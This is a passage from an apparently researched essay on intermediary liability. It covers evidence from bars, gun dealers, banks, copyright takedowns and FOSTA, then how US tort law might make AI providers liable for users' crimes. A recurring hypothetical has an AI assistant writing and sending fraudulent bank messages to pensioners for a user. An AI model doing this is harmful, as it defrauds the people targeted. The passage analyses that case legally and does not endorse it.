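States can also send police into bars to catch staff who serve drunk customers. Rammohan and colleagues found only two good enough studies of this, and their results conflicted. In a Michigan county, bars became less likely to serve actors who pretended to be drunk. In Washington State, bars in the programme increased their sales to such actors by 82.6 per cent compared with other bars, although the police arrested fewer drunk drivers who had come from them. The reviewers concluded they couldn't tell whether enforcement worked. They also cite survey research in which servers were more careful where they thought a lawsuit was likely, but usually not where enforcement was heavier. One likely reason is that the police rarely enforced these laws at all.

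More recent studies have mostly looked at drivers under 21 and find smaller effects of bar liability or none. *New research reveals nine laws particularly effective*, from the American research institute NORC, links bar liability to a 2.5 per cent fall in NORC's measure of fatal crashes involving underage drinking drivers. *A comprehensive examination of U.S. laws enacted to reduce alcohol-related crashes* (2015) tested 23 laws together on data from 1982 to 2010. In that study, bar liability didn't appear to affect teenagers' crashes as much as rules on alcohol consumption or on the number of places selling alcohol.

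These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Teenagers do much of their drinking outside bars, so liability for bars should affect them less than it affects adults. The rule has also weakened. From the late 1990s many states capped the damages victims could win or made their cases harder to prove, and Rammohan and colleagues warn that the older findings may no longer apply. Bar liability seems fairly likely to have reduced deaths in the 1980s, probably by a few per cent, but its effect today is less clear.

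### Adults who host parties

Some states also hold adults liable if they give teenagers alcohol, or let them drink at a party, and the teenagers then hurt someone. This is called social host liability. *Social host liability*, published by the US government, explains that victims usually sue the teenager first and turn to the host when the teenager can't pay.

Holding parents liable for teenage drinking at parties they host may not reduce harm. Some parents host these parties because they would rather have teenagers drink in their house than in a parked car. If liability frightens those parents into cancelling, the teenagers may drink somewhere less safe and drive home from there.

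Dills (2010), in *Social host liability for minors and underage drunk-driving accidents*, found that social host liability reduced the rate of drunk-driving deaths among 18- to 20-year-olds by 9 per cent. Dills found no effect on deaths in crashes where the driver was sober. This makes safer cars or emptier roads a less likely explanation, because they should have reduced both kinds of death. Survey answers suggested that young people drove drunk less often but drank about as much as before.

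So the parties probably continued in some form. Perhaps parents became more careful about car keys, or the parties moved to places that people could walk home from, but we can't tell from the study what hosts did. A parent has an even better view than a barman, since they know most of the guests and can see who is about to drive. That doesn't help if the teenagers go to an empty house instead, but Dills's figure covers all drunk-driving deaths in the age group, so it already includes deaths after those parties.

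Later estimates are again lower. NORC reports a fall of 1.7 per cent. *Effectiveness of Social Host and Fake Identification Laws* (2014) tested five laws, including social host liability, and reported a significant fall only for laws against supplying fake identity cards. Both studies use a measure based on the mix of drivers in fatal crashes rather than the death rate, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Dills's 9 per cent. But if the effect were that large and reliable, the two studies should probably have found a bigger fall.

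### Gun dealers

In the United States, many people with criminal records can't legally buy a gun from a shop. They can get round this with a straw purchase, in which someone with a clean record buys the gun for them. A dealer can often tell, because one person picks the gun and asks the questions while the other fills in the form and pays. But a dealer who wants the sale can pretend not to notice.

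Webster (2003) reports that about 1 per cent of licensed gun dealers sell most of the guns that police later recover in crimes, so a city can reduce the supply by focusing on a few shops. In November 1998, undercover Chicago police posed as customers at some of these shops. Many of the dozen shops that sold the most crime guns made blatantly illegal sales to them. CBS News reported that the city then sued a dozen suburban gun shops and the firearms industry for $433 million. Federal prosecutors charged people at four of the shops that the police had identified.

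Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers*, studied the results in Chicago, Detroit and Gary, which all combined stings with lawsuits. They counted guns that police recovered from crimes within a year of a shop selling them, since a gun that reaches a criminal so soon probably came through a straw purchase or a trafficker. They then compared the trend before and after the stings with the trend in cities that hadn't run any.

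The flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by about 46 per cent in Chicago, declined gradually in Detroit, and did not change significantly in Gary. The comparison cities had no similar falls at the time of the stings in Chicago and Detroit.

A fall of 46 per cent is far larger than any in the studies of bars, but it is hard to say how much of it was due to liability. Within months, the dealers faced hidden cameras, a huge lawsuit and the prospect of prison, which may well have worried them most. The Illinois Supreme Court threw out Chicago's lawsuit in 2004. As in Texas, the dealers had responded long before anyone knew whether the claim would succeed.

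The study counted new guns from all shops, so its figures would still have included the guns if Chicago's traffickers had simply moved to other dealers, but not if criminals had turned to stolen or ten-year-old guns. A shortage of new guns might also raise street prices and keep some people from getting a gun, but the study didn't measure shootings, so it doesn't show that they fell by 46 per cent as well.

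#### New York's lawsuits

New York City provides a better test of lawsuits on their own. In 2006 it sued 27 dealers in other states whose guns kept turning up in the city's crimes. Private investigators had visited the shops in pairs and acted out obvious straw purchases. Most of the dealers settled. They agreed to train their staff and to let a court-appointed monitor watch their sales, including by video.

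*Spurring Responsible Firearms Sales Practices through Litigation* (Daniel Webster and Jon Vernick, 2013) evaluated New York City's suits against gun dealers. It found that guns the dealers sold after the city took action were more than 80 per cent less likely to turn up in crimes in New York than guns they sold before. The effect is plausible because a salesman who knows that the monitor may watch video of the sale has a good reason to refuse suspicious buyers.

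However, this comparison covers only the dealers that New York sued. If traffickers switched to other shops in the same town, the settlement would look like a success even if they brought just as many guns to New York. The figure is good evidence that the lawsuits changed how these dealers behaved, but much weaker evidence that they made New Yorkers safer. The dealers had also agreed to close supervision, which most plaintiffs don't get from a damages claim.

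Webster's group ran both evaluations, and there seems to be no independent replication of either. Webster has also given evidence in gun litigation, and *Daniel Webster Expert Report* (Webster, 2023) lists both studies. His part in litigation doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a reason for other researchers to check them. New tests are harder to run now because a 2005 federal law blocks many suits against gun sellers.

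Some suits still succeed. Everytown Law, which brings cases against the gun industry, describes a suit it brought with the city of Philadelphia over straw purchases at three gun shops. One shop went bankrupt days before the trial, and the operators of the other two agreed to stop selling guns. This stopped the shops from supplying criminals, but also everyone else, and it doesn't show where their customers went next.

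### Banks and counterfeit goods

Around 2010, much of the world's junk email advertised fake watches, pirated software and unlicensed medicines. The sellers depended on other businesses to register their web addresses, host their sites and ship the goods, and on banks to accept card payments.

*Click Trajectories*, by Kirill Levchenko and colleagues (2011), examined which of these businesses would be hardest for the sellers to replace. The researchers collected three months of spam, followed its links, and grouped the websites by the organisations that ran them. They also bought goods from the sites and worked with a card issuer to identify the bank that received each payment.

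Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 per cent of the goods in the study. A seller who lost a web address could register another within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank took time and money, and few banks would accept this kind of business. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that payments were the best place to intervene, but they hadn't yet seen anyone try it on a large scale.

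In *Priceless* (2012), Damon McCoy and colleagues studied what happened when companies tried to stop banks from processing payments for sellers who copied their products. The pressure on the banks came from these brand owners and the card networks, not from tort suits by victims. A brand owner would buy something from a suspicious site, use the payment record to identify the bank that had processed the sale, and complain to Visa or Mastercard. Banks that accept card payments for merchants must follow the network's rules, which forbid illegal sales, and the network can fine banks that break them. Many banks responded by closing the seller's account.

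The test purchase mattered because the bank could see little on its own. It knew the merchant's stated line of business and the amounts of its sales, but sellers lied about what they sold, and the bank never saw the parcel. The complaint identified the account to close. Brand owners therefore paid most of the cost of detection, which they were willing to do because they were losing sales. An AI provider whose user is defrauding pensioners has no similar third party to find the fraud and report it.

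McCoy and colleagues combined their own purchases with data on brand owners' complaints over two years. After one large software company complained persistently, the trade in counterfeit software largely collapsed. Medicine sellers suffered too, but several survived by moving to new banks.

Sellers also tried to avoid the test purchases. Some refused orders that looked like they came from investigators, or asked customers for proof of identity. This helped protect their bank accounts but drove away genuine customers, few of whom were willing to send a copy of their passport to an online seller of fake Viagra. A seller whose account was closed could also lose the money the bank was holding back to cover refunds. So even sellers who found another bank were usually worse off, whereas a fraudster who loses an AI account loses nothing comparable.

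This research had no comparison group. Companies chose when to complain and targeted the sellers they most wanted to stop, while police and security researchers pursued some of the same sellers. McCoy and colleagues also measured whether sellers could take card payments, not how many people took bad medicines or bought pirated software from someone else. But they saw accounts close soon after complaints and saw the same sellers look for new banks, so it is hard to believe the complaints had no effect.

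## Where has intermediary liability failed or harmed the innocent?

One of Kraakman's examples of gatekeeper liability was a proposal to punish employers who hire immigrants without the right to work. Congress enacted such a rule in 1986, the year his article appeared. It seems to have slowed illegal immigration, but it also led many employers to turn away people who were allowed to work. Later rules for banks and websites also hurt innocent people, and some of those rules may not have reduced the wrongdoing they targeted.

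### Employers and foreign accents

Under the Immigration Reform and Control Act, American employers must check documents showing that each new employee may work in the country. Employers who knowingly hire someone without that right can face fines or criminal charges. Congress foresaw that some employers would protect themselves by rejecting anyone who looked or sounded foreign, so the same act banned such discrimination. Congress also asked its auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), for three annual reports, and would consider repealing the penalties if the third found that they had caused widespread discrimination.

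That report, GAO's *Immigration Reform* (1990), found that the law had led some employers to discriminate. GAO surveyed more than 9,400 employers, a sample representing about 4.6 million, and asked what they had changed because of the law. It estimated that 461,000 employers, or 10 per cent, had begun to discriminate by national origin. About 227,000 had stopped hiring applicants whose looks or accent made the employer suspicious, and 346,000 checked documents only for people who seemed foreign; some did both. Another 430,000 had begun to hire only people born in the United States, or to reject people with temporary work papers. In all, 19 per cent of employers said they had started at least one illegal practice.

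Employers had little reason to falsely admit to this, and some probably kept quiet, so the true share may be higher. But an employer who already disliked hiring foreigners could use the new law as an excuse. GAO had no good measure of discrimination before 1986 and no comparison group of employers not covered by the law, so it had to rely on what employers said about their own motives.

GAO also ran an experiment with the Urban Institute, a research organisation. Pairs of similarly qualified testers applied for the same entry-level jobs at 360 employers in Chicago and San Diego. One tester in each pair was Hispanic with a foreign accent, and the other was a white "Anglo" with no foreign accent. The Anglos received 129 job offers and the Hispanics 85. One lunch company told the Hispanic tester that its counter job was gone. About two hours later, it interviewed the Anglo tester for three minutes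 and offered him the job. The experiment is good evidence of discrimination, but it doesn't show how much of that discrimination was new.

The law was hard for even a well-meaning employer to apply correctly. Workers could prove their status with any of 17 documents, and forgeries were common. An employer who turned away a lawful applicant usually lost little, because somebody else wanted the job. GAO thought that accepting fewer documents, making them harder to forge and requiring employers to check them for everyone would reduce the discrimination. About 78 per cent of employers also wanted a simpler or better system.

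GAO still concluded that the law had apparently reduced illegal immigration. A statistical study by the Urban Institute supported this, and people in two surveys in Mexico said that it had become harder to find work in the United States. About 16 per cent of the unauthorised workers whom inspectors caught in August and September 1989 said that the document checks had made it difficult to find a job. The evidence is inconclusive but suggests that the penalties did some of what Congress wanted, although lawful applicants with foreign accents bore much of the burden.

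### Banks that report too much

Since 1996 American banks have had to file a "suspicious activity report" when they suspect that a customer is laundering money. They can face a large fine for missing laundering, but none for reporting an honest customer. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) showed how this one-sided penalty can lead banks to raise so many false alarms that their reports become less useful.

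In Takáts's model, a bank checks a transfer, gets a rough signal of whether it is criminal, and decides whether to report it. The report is too short to convey how suspicious the bank really is, so investigators learn only whether the bank filed one. If they later prove laundering in a transfer that the bank didn't report, they fine the bank. Once the bank has checked a transfer, it is better off reporting it whenever

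chance of laundering × chance that investigators prove it × fine > cost of filing a report

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering. Its checks flag 90 of those 100, but they also flag 990 of the 9,900 honest transfers. A flagged transfer then has about an 8 per cent chance of being criminal, and an unflagged one about a 0.1 per cent chance. Let a check cost $1 and a report $50, and let investigators uncover one in ten of the criminal transfers that the bank doesn't report. What the bank does depends on the fine:

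- Below about $7,100, the bank saves money by not checking anything, and investigators get no reports.
- Between about $7,100 and $446,000, it checks every transfer and reports the 1,080 that it flags. Investigators can concentrate on those and still have 90 of the 100 criminal transfers in front of them.
- Above $446,000, even the small risk from an unflagged transfer is worth $50 to avoid, so the bank reports all 10,000. Investigators then know no more than if it had reported nothing.

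A higher fine therefore helps up to a point, then destroys the information it was supposed to produce. That point also depends on how hard investigators try. If they uncover two in ten unreported transfers instead of one, the bank starts to report everything at a fine of $223,000. Takáts draws the odd-sounding conclusion that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more and banks will already be more afraid. Takáts also proposes charging banks a fee for each report, so that false alarms cost them money.

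American data from around 2000 fit the model. FinCEN, the government agency that receives the reports, raised its fines for failures to report from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". The people banks had wrongly reported included Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

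These figures don't prove that fines were the cause. Prosecutions began to fall before FinCEN issued its first fines of this kind, although other penalties had been rising since 1996. After the September 2001 attacks, investigators may also have used the reports to trace terrorists, and a count of laundering cases would mostly miss that use.

Evidence from Italy is less discouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports after the inspection, especially if the authorities then took action, and the extra reports were not just low-quality ones. Pressure on banks can evidently produce useful information. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which moderate pressure helps, and Italian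 banks may not have reached the point where they report everything.

American institutions now file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year. Spending an hour on each would take more than 2,000 people working full-time. Most reports can therefore be useful only as entries in a database that investigators search when they already have a suspect.

#### Closing the account

A report that nobody reads may do an honest customer no harm, but losing a bank account is worse. Suppose a small money-transfer business earns its bank $2,000 a year, and the bank sees one chance in a thousand that serving it will lead to a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $5,000, so the bank does better to close the account. If it treats all such customers this way, it will close 999 harmless accounts for every dangerous one.

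Bankers call this de-risking. It has hurt the money-transfer businesses that immigrants use to send money home, as well as charities that work in war zones. Customers often can't correct a mistake, because American law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them. A bank is also a poor judge of how much closing an account hurts. The bank loses $2,000 a year, while the business may have to shut down and its customers may have no other cheap way to support their parents.

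### Copyright takedown notices

American copyright law gives websites a much clearer duty than banks have. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an online service can avoid liability for its users' infringement if it promptly removes material when a copyright holder complains. The service doesn't have to look for infringement itself. The person who posted the material can object by sending a counter-notice.

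Google received only 734 takedown notices between March 2002 and August 2005, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre. Then the film, music and pornography industries began using software that finds suspect links and sends complaints automatically. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined six months of notices from 2013, nearly all sent to Google. The 288,675 notices contained more than 108 million removal requests.

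Urban and her co-authors had law students check a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests by hand. In 4.2 per cent, the material was plainly not the work that the sender complained about. If the sample is typical, that is about 4.5 million mistaken requests in six months. In total, 28.4 per cent of the requests were of questionable validity. For example, the sender might not have identified the work properly, or the use might have been lawful quotation or parody. Some of these requests would have proved valid on a closer look.

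Most of the mistakes in this sample probably did little harm to innocent people. More than two thirds of the requests concerned sites for finding and sharing files, many of which exist mainly for piracy. Some senders were still complaining about links to sites that had shut down the year before.

A second sample, of requests to Google's image search, is more worrying. Most came from individuals and small businesses, and they often concerned pictures on blogs, personal websites and social media. About 70 per cent were questionable. One person had sent more than half of the sample, all of it probably invalid, but without that person's requests the figure was still 36.8 per cent. Image search accounted for only 0.03 per cent of all requests, so it had far fewer errors than web search, but those errors were more likely to affect an ordinary person's own work.

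A careful service could reject bad takedown requests, but it has little reason to take the risk. If it leaves up a file that infringes copyright, it may have to pay large damages. If it removes a lawful one, it loses almost nothing. In interviews with Urban and colleagues, services admitted that they tended to remove material in doubtful cases rather than "bet the company" on one. Google reported removing 97.5 per cent of the links in the requests it received, so it probably granted most of the questionable requests too. Counter-notices rarely corrected these mistakes, because users often didn't understand why their material had disappeared, and objecting could expose them to a lawsuit.

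Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that news reports applied the "almost 30 percent" figure to all takedown notices, when the study by Urban and colleagues mainly covered notices sent to Google. Google also paid for part of the research. Both points are correct, and Urban and colleagues disclose both, though they say Google had no control over the work. Most of the services they interviewed received few notices, read them individually and thought the system worked reasonably well. The trouble seems to arise when services face a one-sided penalty and receive more complaints than they can read.

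### The 2018 sex-trafficking law

The 1996 law that overrode the Prodigy decision protects American websites from liability for most of what their users post. In April 2018 Congress removed part of that protection with FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, which lets victims and states sue websites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. Sex trafficking here means commercial sex involving children, or involving adults subjected to force, fraud or coercion. The act also made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution, with longer sentences for operators who recklessly contribute to trafficking.

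FOSTA's main target was Backpage, the largest American site for sex adverts. A Senate investigation had found that Backpage knowingly published adverts for trafficked people, including children. Craigslist, a general classifieds site, also carried many sex adverts in its personals section, which it closed two days after Congress passed the bill. Two weeks later, and five days before FOSTA became law, federal authorities seized Backpage after charging its founders with money laundering.

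GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that prosecutors had hardly used FOSTA. They had brought one case under its main criminal provision by the end of 2020, and no victim had won damages under it by March 2021. Officials said that the law was still new and that older laws against racketeering and money laundering worked well. GAO couldn't separate FOSTA's effects from those of the Backpage seizure because both happened in the same week, so we can't attribute everything that followed, good or bad, to liability.

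Many of the remaining sites moved their servers and web addresses abroad, which made investigations harder. Backpage had generally answered the FBI's legal requests for information about its users, but a foreign site may ignore them, and a formal request through another government can take months or years. The FBI said in a 2019 document that it had become much less able to find trafficking victims and their traffickers.

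#### Where the adverts went

Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, used data on up to 153 American cities to test whether the loss of the two sites, Backpage and Craigslist, reduced crime. If the closures mattered, crime should have changed most in the cities with far more adverts per person on those sites.

Most of the adverts moved to other sites. By the seventh month after the closures, every 100 adverts that the two sites lost had led to about 73 on the other sites in the data. More than three quarters of the increase went to sites outside the United States. Zeng and colleagues found no detectable effect on reported trafficking, prostitution arrests, murders of women or rapes.

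This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. The study estimated that reported trafficking fell by 2.5 per cent, but the margin of error includes changes of about 25 per cent in either direction. Trafficking reports also depend on what police and charities notice, and GAO's findings suggest that police were noticing less. The study's evidence on displacement is much more convincing because it rests on a direct count of the adverts.

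By contrast, *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, a preliminary draft by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, suggests that FOSTA may have reduced the number of minors sold by traffickers. After the law, prices that customers reported on two review sites rose by 7 to 17 per cent for the youngest-looking group, relative to prices for older people. A smaller supply of minors could explain the rise, but so could young adults leaving the market. The review sites didn't allow anyone to list an age under 18, so the researchers had to infer who might be a minor.

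#### Were sex workers less safe?

Many adults who sold sex by choice had used the closed sites to find customers and check their identities. Opponents of FOSTA feared that losing the sites would push people onto the street, where the work is more dangerous. *The illegal market for sex in the United States* (Shah, 2026) cites an English survey in which 44 per cent of outdoor workers had experienced violence from a client, compared with 18 per cent of indoor workers.

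Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* says studies suggest that losing online platforms forced some sex workers to work on the street in dangerous conditions. Reason's *Deplatforming Doesn't Make Sex Work Safer* describes research led by Melissa Ditmore, which also found that losing these platforms made sex workers' lives worse.

These accounts are compatible with the finding that murders and rapes didn't rise, because the crime figures cover everyone in a city and most victims have nothing to do with the sex trade. Violence against sex workers could increase a lot without changing the total enough for a statistical study to detect. It seems fairly likely that FOSTA and the closures harmed some of the people who had used the sites lawfully or at least peacefully, but it is much less certain how many were harmed and how badly.

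### Pirates who changed sites

Sites that exist mainly for piracy are a useful comparison because they have few innocent customers to harm. In 2011 the police shut down kino.to, a popular German site for pirated films. The economists Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert found that its users soon went back to piracy on rival sites. Zeng and colleagues cite their study as one of two in which action against a few large piracy sites mostly moved people to other sites and had little effect on how much they watched legally.

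Stronger action has sometimes worked better, since customers find it harder to replace many suppliers than one. In other studies of piracy, some users switched to legal services when the authorities closed or blocked enough sites at once. Research on illegal drugs has found a similar pattern. When one or two online drug markets closed, buyers and sellers moved to the remaining ones, but action against many individual sellers reduced sales without an equivalent rise elsewhere.

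Sites for sex adverts have more trouble keeping their payment services than their web addresses, much like the counterfeiters who lost their bank accounts. According to GAO, Backpage worked hard to keep taking credit cards, and constantly applied for new merchant accounts. Its successors also take other forms of payment and hide behind third parties. This takes time and money, but it hasn't put them out of business.

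### Auditors and the client who pays

Auditors have sometimes approved false accounts, even though dishonest companies can't easily replace an auditor who refuses them. The best-known case is Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved years of misleading accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

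Coffee argues in *Understanding Enron* that gatekeepers became more willing to go along with dishonest managers during the 1990s because they had less to fear from lawsuits and more to gain. The Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that investors couldn't sue people who had merely aided a securities fraud, and in 1995 Congress made other securities suits harder to bring. Audit firms were also earning more from selling consulting to the companies they audited. More companies had to correct their published accounts.

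If Coffee is right, the failure came from too little liability. The timing supports this, but the 1990s also brought a stock-market boom and more managers whose pay depended on the share price, which gave companies stronger reasons to cheat. Enron alone proves little, and Coffee calls it "maddeningly idiosyncratic". The general rise in corrected accounts is better evidence.

The case of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, is a warning about very heavy penalties. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice for destroying Enron documents, its clients left, and it collapsed in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, when little of the firm remained. Andersen's collapse cut the number of large audit firms from five to four.

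The same conflict of interest affects the outside law and accounting firms that help companies obey the law and investigate their own misconduct. Eckstein and Shapira, in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, point out that the managers who hire these firms pay them with shareholders' money. Managers want an adviser with a reputation for honesty because that impresses prosecutors, but they may not want one who traces the misconduct back to them.

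Victims of the misconduct rarely sue these advisers. A plaintiff usually has to show at the outset that the adviser acted in bad faith, and the documents that could show this belong to the company, whose managers don't want them in court. Eckstein and Shapira would give shareholders more access to those documents and make liability a real threat, while capping damages to keep advisers from becoming too cautious. They make a good case that the present incentives are bad, but they don't test whether more liability would make advisers stricter, and the experience of banks is a reason to be careful about how much to add.

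AI providers also take money from the people they would have to refuse. But a provider with millions of subscribers loses little revenue by refusing one fraudster, whereas losing Enron would have hurt the people at Andersen who handled its account. A business that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on an AI service is closer to Enron as a customer.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares these cases with those of bars, gun dealers and payment processors, where the evidence of success was better. Visibility is how easily the gatekeeper can recognise the wrongdoing when it has to decide. Displacement is how easily the wrongdoer, or the wrongdoer's customers, can go elsewhere. The cost of a wrong refusal is the harm to a lawful client, not to the gatekeeper. The scores are rough judgements.

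| Gatekeeper | Visibility of wrongdoing | Ease of displacement | Cost of a wrong refusal | Clarity of the duty | What seems to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | High | Medium | Low | Fairly high | Fewer deaths, at least in the 1980s |
| Gun dealers | High for obvious straw purchases | Medium | Medium | High | Fewer new guns reached criminals in some cities |
| Payment processors | Low, until a brand owner complains | Low | High | High | Many counterfeit sellers lost their accounts |
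| Employers | Low | Medium | High | Low | Probably less illegal immigration, but more discrimination |
| Banks reporting laundering | Low | Medium | High if the account closes | Low | Many more reports, of uncertain value |
| Websites receiving copyright notices | Medium | High | Medium | High | Fast removals, including mistaken ones |
| Sites with sex adverts | Low for trafficking | High | High | Low | Most adverts moved, many of them abroad |
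| kino.to | High | High | Low | High | Users went to rival sites |
| Auditors | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Some approved false accounts for clients who paid well |

Gatekeepers were most effective when they could see the wrongdoing or were told about it, and when the wrongdoer couldn't replace them in a few minutes. Both conditions were necessary. Kino.to was obviously a piracy site, but its users could switch to other sites. Auditors were harder to replace, but they had reasons not to examine their clients too closely.

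Innocent people suffered most where the gatekeeper couldn't tell them from wrongdoers and lost little by refusing them. A clear rule protects lawful users only if it also gives the gatekeeper some reason not to refuse them. Websites, for example, know to remove material when they receive a copyright notice, and so they remove lawful material too.

Nine cases are far too few to establish any of this. Four factors with three possible scores each give 81 combinations, and the table contains at most nine. Researchers also tend to study famous successes and failures, so the cases aren't a fair sample of gatekeepers. The cases also involve different kinds of rules. Bars faced lawsuits, banks and employers faced fines, payment processors had contracts with the card networks, and the authorities closed Backpage and kino.to.

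The scoring is also open to hindsight bias. Servers often find drunkenness hard to spot, but a scorer may rate it highly visible because liability for bars seems to have worked. Much depends on single cases. If Webster's evaluations of gun dealers were wrong, only two of the three successes would remain.

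## Are AI providers liable today for what their users do?

They may be, but courts have barely begun to answer the question. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in the United States. OpenAI alone faced more than 50 suits by early September, 37 of them over the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). No court seems to have ordered a provider to pay for a crime that a user committed against somebody else.

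Victims therefore have to rely on law that judges developed for therapists, gun makers, internet companies and book publishers. Much of it is state law, so a claim that fails in Florida could succeed in California.

### Does a provider owe strangers anything?

Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that this duty doesn't depend on a contract, so a company owes it even to strangers whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. In their example, a company releases a powerful model without checking how people could misuse it, and a criminal uses the model to build a computer worm that he couldn't have built without it. They think the company would plausibly be liable under existing law.

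But this duty mainly covers risks that the defendant creates. A passer-by usually has no legal duty to rescue a drowning stranger, and people don't generally have to stop other adults from committing crimes. Plaintiffs will therefore argue that the provider did something harmful, and the provider will argue that it only failed to prevent harm. In the pensioner fraud, the plaintiffs seem to have the better argument, because the provider's assistant wrote and sent the messages.

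The pensioners also face a difficulty because they lost only money. American courts are much less willing to allow negligence claims for purely financial losses than for physical injuries. Many have also held that a bank owes no duty to strangers whom its customer defrauds.

#### Tarasoff

If the provider merely failed to act, a victim's most useful precedent is probably *Tarasoff*. Lior (2026) recounts the facts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors decided he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police. The police found him rational, made him promise to stay away from her and let him go. He then killed her.

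The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a dangerous patient's likely victim. The duty covers therapists who recognised the danger or should have, as long as the victim is reasonably identifiable. Twenty-nine states now impose such a duty. Another 17 allow but do not require therapists to disclose a threat, and four recognise no such duty.

Lior thinks courts could extend a narrow version of the duty to AI companies. A therapist has to break a strong promise of confidentiality to warn somebody, whereas an AI company has usually made a weaker one. A claim based on this duty would also be an ordinary negligence claim, so the victim wouldn't have to prove that the AI was a defective product.

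Lior gives several good reasons to hesitate. Even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and a company's content reviewers may have no clinical training. Unlike Poddar, who named his victim, a chatbot user may talk about violence without naming anyone. A company might also stop monitoring conversations to avoid learning anything it would have to act on. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness. That is probably right for a company that switches off an existing filter, but a small provider that never built one would be harder to condemn.

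It is also unclear when a company knows something. Lior describes a suit against Google by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide after what the complaint calls a romantic relationship with the Gemini chatbot. According to the complaint, Google's system flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it. If no employee read the flags, Google could argue that it didn't know about the danger. The father could reply that under *Tarasoff* it is enough that Google should have known. The same question would arise if Gavalas had killed somebody else.

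### Does the user's crime break the chain of causation?

Van der Merwe and his co-authors describe a modern trend in which a third party's misuse cuts off a defendant's liability only if the defendant couldn't have foreseen it. That trend would make it harder for an AI provider to argue that a user who commits fraud is the only cause of the harm, as courts once held of drunk drivers.

Providers will find it hard to call fraud unforeseeable, because many publicly warn about misuse and OpenAI publishes reports on the scams it finds. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges can stretch foreseeability to reach a result they think fair. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for plainly foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. States disagree about gun makers' liability for mass shootings, and could well disagree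 about AI providers' liability too. If a court lets a claim proceed, a jury will decide whether the provider took enough care.

The victim also has to show that reasonable care would have prevented the harm. If the fraudster could have downloaded an open-weight model and sent the same messages the next day, the provider can argue that its carelessness made no difference. Displacement, which makes providers less effective as gatekeepers, can therefore give them a legal defence. The defence is stronger for fake bank notices than for an attack that only the newest model could have carried out.

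California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would rule out something like Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. But the law leaves other defences available, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. A provider can still argue that the fraudster who used its assistant caused the harm, which is the more natural argument when the assistant did exactly what the fraudster wanted.

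### Is an assistant a product?

Many plaintiffs would rather sue over a defective product than over negligence, because in some product cases the maker is liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that this strict rule suits manufacturing defects, such as a crack that makes a bottle of Coca-Cola explode. An assistant that follows a fraudster's instructions has no such defect. The pensioners would have to argue that its design was defective, for instance because it should have refused.

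When a plaintiff claims that a product was badly designed, most courts weigh its risks against its benefits, and some require the plaintiff to describe a reasonable alternative design. This is fairly close to asking whether the company was careless. The pensioners might propose a filter that looks for mass messages in a bank's name. The provider would answer that the filter would also block real banks, and the court would have to decide whether the filter was worth having. So calling the assistant a product would help the pensioners less than the phrase "strict liability" suggests.

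Courts have traditionally limited product liability to physical things and excluded services, such as an accountant's advice. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024, few courts had considered software, and most of those had decided it wasn't a product unless it was part of a physical one. Sharkey would drop the test of physical form and ask whether the claim concerns something that exposes society to grave and widespread harm. Oddly, whether something is a product would then depend on how dangerous it is.

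At least one judge has treated a chatbot app as a product, to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than ideas its characters expressed. The ruling, by a federal court in Florida in May 2025, let Megan Garcia's claims against Character Technologies go ahead. The parties later settled, so no appeal court reviewed it. The line between design and expressed ideas would also be hard to draw in the pensioner fraud, where the harmful part of the design is that the assistant will write certain words.

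Even if an assistant is a product, its maker may not be responsible for what somebody else does with it. On this question, Sharkey relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer of bare turbines could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that other people added later. By analogy, the maker of an image generator might have to act once it learned that people were adapting it to produce sexual images of children. The analogy is weakened by the fact that *DeVries* was a maritime case. The Court also limited the duty to equipment that required the dangerous part, whereas an image generator works without the harmful adaptation.

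### Did the provider help the wrongdoer?

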